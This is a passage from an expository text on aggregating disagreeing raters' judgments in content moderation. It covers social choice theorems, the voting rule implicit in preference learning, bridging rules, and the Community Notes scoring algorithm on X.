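If demographic groups were good stand-ins for values, knowing a person's group should make their judgments easier to predict. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* with 147,297 judgments by about 2,600 Americans on five tasks, including rating the offensiveness of Reddit comments. They trained a language model to predict each judgment from one of three inputs: the text alone, the text plus the rater's age, gender, race and education, or the text plus an arbitrary ID number for the rater.

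When the model had already seen other judgments by the same rater, demographics improved its predictions a little, and the rater's ID number improved them much more. Adding demographics to the ID number did not improve them further. When the model had not seen any judgments by the rater, adding demographics to the text hardly improved its predictions.

The researchers then found that the gains from demographics in the first test came mainly from raters whose combination of traits was unique in the data. Raters who shared a common profile saw no consistent gain. If only one rater is a Black man aged 35 to 39 with a high school education, his traits identify him, and the model can link them to his past judgments. This might also explain part of the improvement that jury learning achieved with demographic groups alone.

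Explaining disagreement with ever finer groups has a similar problem. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) reports that grouping raters by gender barely reduced disagreement about the safety of chatbot conversations, while combining gender, ethnicity, age, locality and education reduced it substantially. But smaller groups have less room for disagreement, and a group with only one rater can't have any. Testing the groups on new raters would show whether the groups capture shared views or just single out individuals.

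Orlikowski and colleagues used only four traits, leaving out religion and sexual orientation, which had larger effects than race in the survey by Kumar and colleagues. Orlikowski and colleagues also acknowledge an earlier study in which demographics predicted individual ratings better than ID numbers did.

Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern when they adjusted the threshold of Perspective API. Setting a separate threshold for each demographic group improved accuracy by at most 21 percent, while setting one for each person improved it by 86 percent. The 86 percent figure is probably inflated. Accuracy with the common threshold was only 37 percent, which left a lot of room for improvement, and the researchers seem to have chosen and tested each personal threshold on the same 20 or so comments.

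### How weak predictors can change outcomes

Demographics can matter for a platform's decisions even when they barely help predict an individual rater's verdict. When 33 percent of women and 30 percent of men would remove a contested comment, the best guess for any one rater is "keep," and knowing the rater's gender doesn't change that. But if the platform sent a million such comments to one reviewer each, a pool of women would remove about 330,000 and a pool of men about 300,000.

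Majority voting can magnify a small difference between groups when opinion is almost evenly split. Suppose 55 percent of one group and 45 percent of another would remove a certain kind of post. Guessing a rater's verdict from her group would be right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. A panel of five from the stricter group would remove the post 59 percent of the time, and a panel of five from the other group 41 percent of the time. With panels of 101, the figures would be 84 and 16 percent.

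The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual is like from a group's average. A platform commits it when it assumes that one woman holds the average view of women and so treats her verdict as what women think. Gender predicts individual verdicts badly, but a platform would be making the opposite mistake if it concluded from this that an all-male pool would do no harm.

Studies that look for strong effects can also miss small average ones. In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed four datasets of harmful language, including Kumar and colleagues' dataset, with a statistical method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero. In two of the datasets, no rater characteristic had a clear effect on its own. Some characteristics mattered only in combination or for particular posts. Among conservative raters in one dataset, older people gave lower hate speech ratings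 than younger people, but among liberal raters they gave higher ones. In another dataset, women tended to give higher toxicity ratings to posts with slurs about prostitution. An average over all posts would hide much of such a difference.

### Choosing raters by their values

A platform that wants to represent values could try to measure them directly. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had a language model read some of a rater's past judgments and write a short description of the values behind them. A second model used the description to predict the rater's other judgments. On the data from Kumar and colleagues, even 18 demographic variables added little. Sorting raters into four groups by these descriptions worked better than sorting them by how important religion was to them, the most predictive single trait. Demographics did much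 better on a survey of American political opinions, mainly because the survey recorded party affiliation.

The comparison gives value descriptions an advantage because the researchers grouped raters using judgments they had already made. A platform cannot do this for new recruits, but it could give them a questionnaire. Maurer and colleagues randomly split the 4,309 raters in an international dataset into two halves. The importance raters gave to "care", meaning protecting vulnerable people from harm, was the only characteristic with a clear independent effect in both halves. Xu and Jurgens also cite research in which moral values influenced judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

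Demographic quotas may not produce a balanced mix of values among raters. *That is Unacceptable* (2025) reports no statistically significant link between raters' demographic traits and their scores on five moral concerns, including care and loyalty. The result does not rule out a link, but moral views varied widely within each demographic group.

Selecting people by their values creates problems of its own. Applicants could lie to get a seat, and whoever wrote the questionnaire would decide which values counted. A platform also couldn't use a census to check whether its raters were representative, as it can with age, because censuses don't record how many people put free expression before safety.

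Recruiting by group still makes sense for posts that affect a particular group, if the platform consults enough of that group's members. Maurer and colleagues suggest having many women from different backgrounds judge posts with slurs aimed at women. Users may also find a panel fairer if it includes people like them, even if its decisions stay the same.

Platforms have reason to record raters' demographics even if they don't use them to choose raters. Sorensen and colleagues recommend collecting this data to check for disparities between groups. A platform that knew only its raters' values could not tell whether its decisions left women or Black users exposed to more content they find toxic than other users are.

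## Voting on moderation decisions

A platform needs an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning its raters' verdicts into one decision. In the running example, the choice of rule determines whether the post stays up. If every rater's vote counts equally, removal gets four out of ten votes and the post stays up. If the two groups count equally, support for removal is the average of 25 percent in group A and 100 percent in group B, which is 62.5 percent, and the post comes down.

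Social choice theory studies which conditions an aggregation rule can meet and which conflict. A platform can use it to see what it gives up by choosing one rule over another, but not to determine which conditions matter most.

### Two options

In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives them as follows.

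- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if voters swap ballots with each other, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move towards an option, the result never moves away from it, and any such move breaks a tie.

Giving the two groups equal weight violates anonymity. Suppose a rater in group B who would remove the post swaps ballots with a rater in group A who would keep it. The total is still 4–6, but support for removal is now 37.5 percent in group A and 50 percent in group B. The average is about 44 percent, so the post stays up. A platform that weights groups equally therefore has to explain why the result should depend on who cast each vote.

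The platform could argue that group B has more at stake. Majority rule produces the greatest total benefit if everyone gains equally from getting their way. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when stakes differ, each vote should be weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. If stakes are equal within each group, removal produces the greater total benefit once a member of group B has more than twice as much at stake as a member of group A. The platform would need evidence of how much the post matters to the members of each group, because the groups' sizes do not measure this.

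Platforms often have good reasons to violate neutrality. Requiring a two-thirds vote for removal makes keeping the post the default, much as a criminal court presumes innocence. A platform might reverse the default for credible threats. It could also require 60 percent for either outcome and send the remaining posts to senior staff. Staff would then decide the most contested posts, and the rule would violate positive responsiveness, because a deadlock can remain after someone changes their vote.

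### Cycles among three options

Platforms can also put a warning label on a post, and this third option creates a new problem. Suppose three stakeholders rank the options like this:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakeholder 1 | Remove | Label | Leave |
| Stakeholder 2 | Label | Leave | Remove |
| Stakeholder 3 | Leave | Remove | Label |

The third stakeholder may think a label shames the author for as long as the post is up, while a removal is at least over quickly. Each stakeholder's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Two of the three prefer removing the post to labelling it, two prefer labelling it to leaving it alone, and two prefer leaving it alone to removing it. Whichever option the platform chooses, two stakeholders would have preferred the same alternative.

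If the platform holds two votes, with the winner of the first facing the remaining option, whoever sets the order picks the winner, because the option held back for the second vote always wins. If the first vote is between labelling the post and leaving it as it is, labelling wins and then loses to removal. If the first vote is between removal and labelling, removal wins and then loses to leaving the post as it is.

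If three people ranked three options at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle. Real opinions are not random, so platforms could face cycles more or less often than this.

Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule could avoid such trouble, and answered the question while still a graduate student, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts. He considered five conditions:

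1. The rule accepts any combination of individual rankings.
2. It produces a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
3. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
4. The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
5. There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences always prevail.

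Arrow proved that no rule can meet all five conditions when at least two people rank at least three options. Majority voting on each pair fails the second condition, and letting one executive decide fails the fifth. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that avoiding dictators and vetoes generally means weakening the fourth condition. Many rules weaken it, and they can disagree completely. Here is the paper's example of 23 voters, with the options renamed for moderation.

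| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | Leave, label, remove |
| 4 | Leave, remove, label |
| 9 | Label, remove, leave |
| 4 | Remove, leave, label |
| 2 | Remove, label, leave |

The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place, and removal wins with 25 points. Instant runoff eliminates removal because it has the fewest first places, then passes those ballots to the voters' next choices, so leaving the post alone wins 12–11. Ranked pairs breaks the cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, and the label wins.

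Another response to a cycle is to draw lots. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes maximal lotteries, which give each option a probability such that no other option or mix of options would beat the lottery on average. For the three stakeholders above, each action would get a one-in-three chance. This treats the stakeholders evenly but, like any removal by lot, could treat identical posts differently.

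### When a strictness scale prevents cycles

A platform can also avoid the limits of Arrow's theorem if its users' preferences follow certain patterns, because the voting rule then doesn't have to handle every possible combination of preferences. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists Economists and Calculators* describes single-peaked preferences as the best-known pattern. Preferences are single-peaked if the options lie on a line and each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite in either direction.

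Leaving a post up, labelling it and removing it can be ordered from lenient to strict. Preferences over this order are single-peaked as long as nobody ranks labelling last, and majority votes then cannot form a cycle. If an odd number of voters are lined up by how strict their favourite option is, the middle voter and everyone on the stricter side prefer the middle voter's favourite to any more lenient option, and together they are a majority. By the same reasoning, the middle voter and everyone on the more lenient side form a majority that prefers it to any stricter option. If the third stakeholder ranked the options leave, label, remove, labelling would beat each alternative by two votes to one.

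A strictness scale works if people compare the actions on a single dimension, such as how much each restricts the speaker, but fails if they also care about something else. A free-speech advocate might prefer an open removal, which the author can appeal, to a secret reduction in reach, even though the removal is stricter. Someone targeted by a slur might think a label is worse than either alternative, because it shows that the platform recognised the harm and kept the post up anyway.

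Even a few such people can create a cycle. Suppose 49 percent of raters rank removal first, labelling second and leaving the content up third, while another 49 percent rank labelling first, leaving it up second and removal third. If the last 2 percent rank leaving it up first, removal second and labelling third, then removal beats labelling with 51 percent, labelling beats leaving it up with 98 percent, and leaving it up beats removal with 51 percent. A platform can check for cycles by asking a sample of raters to rank all the actions instead of naming a favourite.

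### Voting on reasons or on verdicts

Voting cycles can occur only with three or more options, but a two-option decision can also go wrong if the platform has to give reasons for it. Suppose a rule requires removing a post if the post both targets and demeans a protected group. Three moderators apply the two tests.

| | Targets a protected group? | Demeans the group? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
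| Moderator 1 | Yes | Yes | Remove |
| Moderator 2 | Yes | No | Keep |
| Moderator 3 | No | Yes | Keep |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Keep |

When a rule requires removing any post that meets two tests, separate majorities of moderators may find that a post meets each test, even though most moderators would keep it because they think it fails one of them. This conflict is called the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that the problem is general, since no method of combining individual judgments that meets a few plausible conditions can guarantee consistent judgments on connected questions.

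Moderators can vote on each test, with the platform deriving the verdict from the results, or they can vote on the verdict directly. If they vote on the verdict and the post stays up, a member of the targeted group could reasonably ask which test for removal it did not meet, and the platform would have no answer that a majority of its moderators accepts. Voting on the tests gives the platform consistent reasons, which later moderators can follow and an appeal can examine one at a time. The drawback is that the post comes down even though only one moderator in three thinks it should.

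The two procedures also have different error rates. Suppose each moderator gets each test right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If a post meets both tests, voting on the tests removes it 80 percent of the time, and voting on the verdict removes it 70 percent of the time. If a post targets a group without demeaning it, voting on the tests wrongly removes it 9 percent of the time, and voting on the verdict does so 7 percent of the time. So voting on the verdict is more lenient when a rule requires two findings.

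A platform that must give reasons for its decisions should have moderators vote on the tests, because it shouldn't give an explanation that its own moderators reject. But it should also record their verdicts, and ask them to discuss any post where the majority verdict differs from the result of the vote on the tests. The platform should also be careful about how it divides a rule into tests, since this can change the outcome. If the only test had been "Does this post demean a protected group?", the same three moderators would have kept the post.

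### The voting rule inside preference learning

Developers of language models use an aggregation rule too, often without choosing it. In standard preference learning, raters see two options and pick the better one. Engineers then fit a score *u* to each option so that the predicted probability of a rater preferring *a* to *b* is

e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*)).

The Bradley–Terry model assumes a single set of scores, with disagreement as noise around it. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) asked what happens when raters really differ. They use "hidden context" for anything that affects judgments but isn't given to the model, such as who the rater is. They proved that the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, defined here as an option's average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every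 pair is compared equally often, and each option has a separate score that the engineers can set freely.

In the best fit, each option's average predicted win rate equals its actual win rate. Raising an option's score raises its predicted win rate, so an option that wins more often must get a higher score.

Suppose six raters rank the actions leave, label, remove, and four rank them label, remove, leave.

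| | Borda points | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 12 | 60% | 0 |
| Label | 14 | 70% | 0.31 |
| Remove | 4 | 20% | −1.24 |

The label gets the highest score, although six of the ten raters would rather leave the post alone. The model predicts that 58 percent of raters prefer the label to leaving the post alone, but only 40 percent do.

The label may still be a good choice, since nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours options that are broadly acceptable, and that critics object to its preference for the bland over the distinctive. A platform might well want a compromise for contested posts. But it should choose one deliberately, because small technical decisions can reverse the outcome:

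- If engineers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, as Halpern and colleagues report that many developers do, the model follows the Copeland rule. This ranks options by how many majority contests they win. Leaving the post wins both of its contests and comes first.
- If engineers draw the options for comparison from a mix in which removal makes up less than a fifth, leaving the post also comes first, because the label meets its easiest opponent less often.

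The theorem does not affect a classifier trained only on keep-or-remove verdicts, because the Borda count and majority rule agree when there are only two options. It matters if a platform trains a model on comparisons between several actions, or moderates with a language model trained on such comparisons.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect hidden context by giving each option a range of scores instead of a single score. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The responses explained 89 percent of the variation in scores when the model was trained on the helpfulness data alone, 77 percent for harmlessness alone, and only 53 percent for the two combined. A platform that had not stored its raters' identities could use this method to find which actions divide them, but it would still need a rule for choosing between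 those actions.

### Proposals for choosing the rule openly

Conitzer and colleagues want developers to make the aggregation rule an explicit part of the system. In one proposal, a jury ranks the options and a published rule merges the rankings before training. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative sample would rate the options, and the system holds a simulated vote whenever it has to decide. This resembles jury learning, except that it requires choosing a voting rule as well as the make-up of the jury.

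A good rule helps only if the model can follow it. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied models that score each option by a weighted sum of its features. They proved that standard preference learning can violate both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even with complete rankings from every voter. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one option above another if every voter does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the model to match the majority's preference on every pair of options, provided that a single ranking does this and the model can express that ranking.

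A model can overrule a unanimous vote because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and the best overall fit may misrank two options even when every rater agrees on their order. For example, every rater might prefer labelling a post that contains a reclaimed slur to removing it, and the model could still score removal higher because of what it learned from other comparisons.

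Ge and colleagues designed an alternative that meets both conditions:

1. Exclude every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference.
2. Count how many majority contests each option wins.
3. Among the options that the model is able to rank first, put the one with the most wins in first place.
4. Fill the remaining places in the same way.

Their results are theoretical, and a proof that a method can fail does not show how often it will. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes an algorithm that violated the two conditions less often than standard preference learning on both synthetic and real data, including data with cycles.

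Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, built a small version of a system that votes on each decision. First, the system learns a reward model for each person, which scores options as that person would. These models all combine the same basic scoring functions and differ only in their weights. Second, a language model proposes several decisions, a jury of reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Third, developers regularly recruit new people and learn only their weights, which takes far fewer resources than retraining the whole system.

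Freedman tested it with simulated people from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, whose moral priorities she specified by hand. Juries of 30 chose between answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The four rules picked the same answer in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from one century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three centuries. On gender equality, plurality voting (where the answer with the most first choices wins) and instant runoff usually picked the sixteenth-century jury's favourite, while the Borda count and the Copeland rule usually picked the twentieth-century jury's.

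A test with three questions and invented voters cannot show how often the voting rule matters in practice. But the pattern makes sense, because rules that rely on first choices favor a group that votes as a bloc, and the sixteenth-century jurors agreed with each other more than any other group did.

The third stage could be useful for moderation, since attitudes change and communities reclaim words. Freedman proves that if values shift by at most *δ* per period, and the jury includes people from the last *w* periods, outdated jurors add at most (*w* − 1)*δ*/2 to the gap between the jury and the population. A jury drawn from the last five years would lag by up to two years' worth of change. A shorter window reduces the lag but leaves fewer jurors, who may represent the population less well.

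### Strategic voting and strength of preference

The six-to-four example assumes that the raters rank the options honestly. Suppose the four who want a label actually prefer leaving the post up to removing it. If they rank the options that way, leaving the post up gets 16 points and the label gets 14. If they instead rank leaving it up last, that option drops to 12 points and the label wins. The platform sees only the rankings, so it cannot tell whether these raters are voting tactically or really like that option least.

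No change of voting rule will remove the problem entirely. Conitzer and colleagues note that every reasonable rule sometimes rewards dishonest votes, as Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. Some rules are still safer in particular settings. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters score a response 3, 6 and 6 out of 10. If the first rater reports 0 instead of 3, the average falls from 5 to 4, closer to her honest score, but the median stays at 6. A platform that asks raters how severe a post is could therefore use the median. Jury learning averages its jurors' scores, so a rater who exaggerated throughout the training data could shift later verdicts toward her view. Online votes are also vulnerable to people with several accounts, and the median gives little protection if one person controls half of the votes.

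The median resists exaggeration because it ignores how far most scores are from the middle, but this means it can also miss how seriously a decision affects a minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so it learns not to mention the grants. The majority gains a little convenience, while poorer students may miss information they need to afford college. The same problem arises in moderation when a slur mildly amuses many readers and frightens a few.

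Even unlimited comparisons between two moderation decisions may not show which one produces more benefit overall, because they don't record how strongly each rater prefers one. Suppose six raters prefer leaving a post up to labelling it, by one unit of benefit each, and four prefer the label. The vote is 6–4 however strongly the four prefer it. Leaving the post up produces more total benefit if they prefer the label by one unit each, but labelling it produces more if they prefer the label by five. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

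Halpern and colleagues cite research showing that asking each person for two comparisons can, under certain assumptions, reveal much more than asking for one, and that response times also carry information about how strongly people feel. But a platform that gives more weight to strong feelings also gives people a reason to exaggerate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Measuring stakes separately, for example by studying whether targets of a slur post less after seeing it, seems safer than letting voters declare how much their own votes should count.

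### Choosing the options and the voters

One objection to all these methods is that somebody must first choose the options and the voters, and those choices are already value judgments. The Borda count is especially sensitive to which options are offered. In the six-to-four example, suppose the platform splits "leave" into "leave" and "leave and notify the person who reported it", and every rater ranks the second version just below the first. With four options, a first place is worth three points. Leaving the post now gets 22 points and the label 18, so the winner changes even though no rater has changed how they rank the original options.

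Conitzer and colleagues call such near-duplicates clones, and show that they can also change the result of a plurality vote. If 52 percent of voters want a label and 48 percent want removal, offering two wordings of the label could split its supporters into two groups of 26 percent, and removal would win. Freedman mainly used instant runoff because clones do not affect it in this way, which matters when a language model writes the options and many are similar. Under any voting rule, the result is still limited to the options the platform offers.

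Who votes matters just as much, as the allocation of jury seats showed. Freedman acknowledges that value judgments go into choosing the jury, the questions and the voting rule, and warns that a process that looks democratic could hide unrepresentative results.

The objection is right that a vote cannot justify its own ground rules, but that does not make all ground rules equally good. As with jury seats, a platform cannot avoid choosing ground rules by staying silent about them, because many machine learning systems already aggregate preferences implicitly (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*).

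A platform can also apply several defensible voting rules to the same votes to see whether the choice of rule matters. If one vote per rater, equal group weights and a two-thirds requirement all keep a post up, the platform can leave it up without deciding which rule is fairest. In the running example the rules give different results, so the platform has to defend its choice of rule as well as its decision about the post. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes a related approach of preparing a small set of policies that perform well across many aggregation rules and letting people make the final choice.

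## Requiring agreement across opposed groups

Giving the two groups in the running example equal weight removes the post, because group B's unanimous support for removal makes up for weak support in group A. Bridging prevents this by giving weight to support from people who usually disagree with each other, so extra votes on one side cannot replace missing votes on the other.

### A majority on each side

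A simple bridging rule acts only when a majority of each group agrees. Neither option passes in the running example.

| | Group A | Group B | Majority in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 25% | 100% | No |
| Keep | 75% | 0% | No |

The platform still has to keep or remove the post, so the outcome depends on its default. If posts stay up unless both groups want them removed, this one stays up, which puts the speaker's freedom ahead of group B's objection. If posts are withheld until both groups approve them, it comes down, which puts the objection first. Majority rule needs a default only for ties, but bridging needs one for every post that divides the groups, so choosing the default decides most of the hard cases in advance.

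Bridging is stricter than majority rule and usually looser than unanimity. If eight of ten raters are in group A and two are in group B, six raters from group A can outvote everyone else under majority rule, and any one rater can block a decision under unanimity. Under bridging, a decision can pass with seven votes if five come from group A and two from group B. But group B is so small that either member can block a decision alone. Each group a platform adds also gets a veto, so the way it draws the groups matters as much as the rule.

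When two camps are the same size, very broad support guarantees a majority in both. If 84 percent of people want a post removed, at least 68 percent of each camp must want it removed, because support in the other camp can't exceed 100 percent. The default applies to closer questions. These would include the false headlines in the survey by Appel and colleagues, which Democrats usually wanted removed and Republicans usually did not.

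### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest working example of bridging is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". According to X, a note appears publicly under the post if enough contributors from different points of view rate it helpful. The note doesn't remove the post, and if raters never agree, readers see the post without a note.

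X infers points of view from past ratings instead of asking people about their politics. The software codes the three ratings as 1, 0.5 and 0, and predicts each one with the formula

*m* + *b* + *h* + *uv*.

Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, explain the terms:

- *m* is the overall mean, which reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
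- *b* is the rater's leniency, since some people approve of nearly everything.
- *h* is the note's helpfulness, meaning the approval that leniency and viewpoint do not explain.
- *u* and *v* are the positions of the rater and the note on a single line. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero, which raises the predicted rating, and negative if they are on opposite sides.

The software finds the values that best fit all the ratings, but it penalises large values, a technique called regularisation. X multiplies the square of each helpfulness score by 0.15 but the square of each position by only 0.03, so the penalty is larger for explaining a rating by helpfulness than by viewpoint.

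Suppose many raters, all at position 1, rate a note 0.6 higher than their leniency and the overall mean would predict. The software could fit these ratings by giving the note a helpfulness of 0.6 and a position of 0, for a penalty of 0.15 × 0.6² = 0.054. The lowest penalty, 0.009, comes from a helpfulness of 0.1 and a position of 0.5, so the product *uv* accounts for most of the one-sided support. If just as many raters at position −1 also rate the note 0.6 higher than predicted, no position can fit both sets of ratings, and the note's helpfulness has to be close to 0.6.

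In the core version of the algorithm, a note needs a helpfulness score of at least 0.40 and a position between −0.5 and 0.5. It must also pass other checks, such as having enough "helpful" ratings. A note can pass with support from both sides, but not from only one.

Regularisation also draws new raters' positions towards zero until they have rated enough notes to reveal a viewpoint. If the raters in the example were all at zero, the product would be zero and their support would count fully towards helpfulness. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, consider this a strength because it keeps the estimates stable, and a vulnerability because it treats newcomers as the neutral judges whose approval counts most.

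Notes with few ratings face a further obstacle. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, calculates that the penalty works as if every note started with about nine imaginary ratings showing no helpfulness. If *k* real ratings are on average *r* higher than the other terms predict, the note's helpfulness is roughly

*h* = *r* × *k*/(*k* + 9).

When *r* is 0.6, a note needs 18 ratings to reach 0.40. When *r* is 0.5, it needs 36.

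Under this formula, a mildly favourable rating can also disqualify a note, whereas under majority rule an extra vote in favour never hurts. If a note has exactly 18 ratings averaging 0.6, one more rating that is only 0.2 higher than expected lowers its score from 0.40 to 0.39, and the note no longer qualifies.

### Why ratings cannot show who is neutral

The algorithm needs a zero point on its line because it defines a note's helpfulness as the approval the note would get from a rater at that point. *Can Ideologues Agree on Quality?* (Gamba, Ha and colleagues, 2026) proves that ratings alone cannot determine where that point should be.

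In their example, three raters have true positions of −0.5, 0 and 2. Note A leans left, at −1, and has a true quality of 0.8. Note B leans right, at 1, and has a true quality of 0.6. Each rating is the note's quality plus the product of the rater's and note's positions, on an unbounded scale. If the software puts the neutral point at 1 instead of 0, every rater's position falls by 1, and the qualities become 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 for note A and 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 for note B.

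| True position | Shifted position | Rating of note A | Rating of note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | −1.2 | 2.6 |

Both sets of numbers produce all six ratings exactly. For example, the first rater's rating of note A is 1.3 either way, since 0.8 + (−0.5)(−1) and −0.2 + (−1.5)(−1) both equal 1.3. Yet note A ranks higher in the original version and note B ranks higher in the shifted one. More ratings would not settle which note is better, because the same shift works for any number of raters and notes.

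The proof assumes that ratings follow the formula and that each note has a true quality. It applies to any two notes with different leanings and to any method that uses only ratings. A platform can avoid its conclusion only by adding information beyond ratings or by deciding who counts as neutral.

Regularisation affects where the neutral point falls, without anyone discussing where it should be. Gamba and colleagues prove that the software puts it somewhere between the true neutral point and the average rater's position. The software is therefore guaranteed to rank notes correctly only if the average rater is neutral. This second result needs stronger assumptions, including a single axis of disagreement, precise ratings, very light penalties, and no link between a note's quality and its leaning. In simulations with equal penalties on quality and position, the neutral point moved about halfway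 to the average rater's position when that rater was only mildly partisan. X puts a heavier penalty on quality than on position, which should reduce the shift if the other assumptions hold.

Gamba and colleagues did not test the theorem on real Community Notes data or include X's additional checks, some of which may limit the damage. For example, moving the neutral point by 0.2 changes a note's quality by 0.2 times its position, which is less than 0.1 for any note that meets X's limit on position.

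Notes that both sides strongly support are even safer. The formula is a straight line in the rater's position, so if raters at −0.5 and 2 both give a note at least 0.7, anyone between them would too. The note's quality is then at least 0.7 no matter where the neutral point lies between them. Neither note in the example has this much support from both sides. The theorem is therefore a problem mainly for notes that one side likes much more than the other. A platform could avoid this problem by requiring high approval from each side separately, as the simple two-group rule does.

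Gamba and colleagues also suggest using expert ratings, which would make the experts' viewpoint the neutral one, or signs of quality such as whether a note cites sources. These remedies suit factual notes. But if different values lead raters to disagree about whether a slur should stay up, there may be no true quality for an expert to judge, and choosing the neutral point means choosing whose values to treat as the standard.

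### A second axis of disagreement

A single line may also leave out some of the disagreements that a note has to bridge. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted X's basic model to 212.9 million public ratings of 2.3 million notes, placing each rater and note on two axes instead of one. The first axis matched left–right politics. They interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Adding the second axis improved the model's predictions of ratings not used to fit it, and a third added little.

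Two conservatives may disagree about whether to believe a public health agency. If both find a note about vaccines helpful, they have agreed despite that difference, but X's model treats their viewpoints as similar and gives their agreement little weight.

Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided raters politically. X had published 71.5 percent of those nearest the middle of the second axis, but only 11.7 percent of those furthest from it. The missing axis may not be what kept the other notes from appearing, because the model with two axes gave them the same low helpfulness scores as the model with one. Some may simply be worse notes. Adding an axis would show who supports them, but X would still have to decide whether to require agreement across that divide too.

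Andreou and Sirivianos's test on unseen ratings favours two axes over one. Two points from Goyal and colleagues support keeping one axis: a typical rater judges fewer than 1 percent of notes, so extra positions could fit noise, and a single dimension explains more than 83 percent of the variation in votes in the US Congress. But Andreou and Sirivianos cite research showing that strong party polarisation can make votes line up on one dimension even when legislators disagree about several things. Their test is also more direct evidence about Community Notes than an analogy with Congress.

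### Notes that never appear and notes that disappear

About nine in ten proposed notes never appear publicly. Most of these get stuck in the status "Needs More Ratings", many of them because too few people have rated them. Some are there because raters who disagree cannot reach a consensus, which is how the Columbia Journalism Review describes the status as a whole.

Laprevotte rebuilt X's core algorithm and examined 529,847 pending notes that passed every check except the 0.40 threshold. For 178,783 of them, or 34 percent, more ratings as favourable as those the note already had would have put it over the threshold. Of the notes in this group that were at least 180 days old, 69 percent had received no ratings from eligible raters after their first three days. Later raters might have been less favourable than early ones, so 34 percent is an estimate of how many notes lacked ratings, not of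 how many deserved to appear.

Several changes could reduce the backlog. Since late 2025, X has used a second model to publish some notes with fewer ratings. Laprevotte proposes publishing a note if, on each side of the political axis, its support is at least as strong and its opposition at least as weak as for several notes that X has already published. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published 35,945 that X had not. A sample of Community Notes raters judged these notes about as helpful as those that only X's algorithm had published. But because the rule is based on X's past decisions, it could repeat any bias in them.

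Goyal and colleagues propose giving more influence to raters whose judgments, after the model removes the effect of viewpoint, are close to its estimates of quality. On heavily rated notes from before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26 to 40 percent fewer ratings to match the accuracy of the standard model. They had no independent measure of quality, so they measured accuracy as agreement with estimates from a fuller set of ratings. A rater who disagrees for reasons that the political axis doesn't capture could look unreliable and lose influence.

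Notes can disappear after X displays them. Chuai and colleagues studied 437,396 notes written between November 2022 and mid-2024, of which X displayed 43,782. Of those, 13,202, or 30.2 percent, later lost their "helpful" status. Ratings increased sharply once a note appeared. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author became more supportive, while those who usually disagreed became more hostile. Notes about politics or health, and notes on posts by influential users, were more likely to disappear.

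Some of these reversals are probably corrections. A small, unusually friendly group of raters may first get a note shown, and a larger group may then find a fault in it. But the split between friendly and hostile raters suggests that some notes lose their status because publicity attracts partisans. Chuai and colleagues estimate that hostile raters contributed substantially to the disappearances. Their data predate X's latest changes, so the current rate could differ.

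### Polarisation before and after bridging

Community Notes, which began as a pilot called Birdwatch in January 2021, did not use bridging until 28 February 2022. Before then, it published a note if at least 84 percent of raters found it helpful, whoever they were. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared the eight months before the change with the seven months after it, using 8,805 English-language notes and 4,367 contributors.

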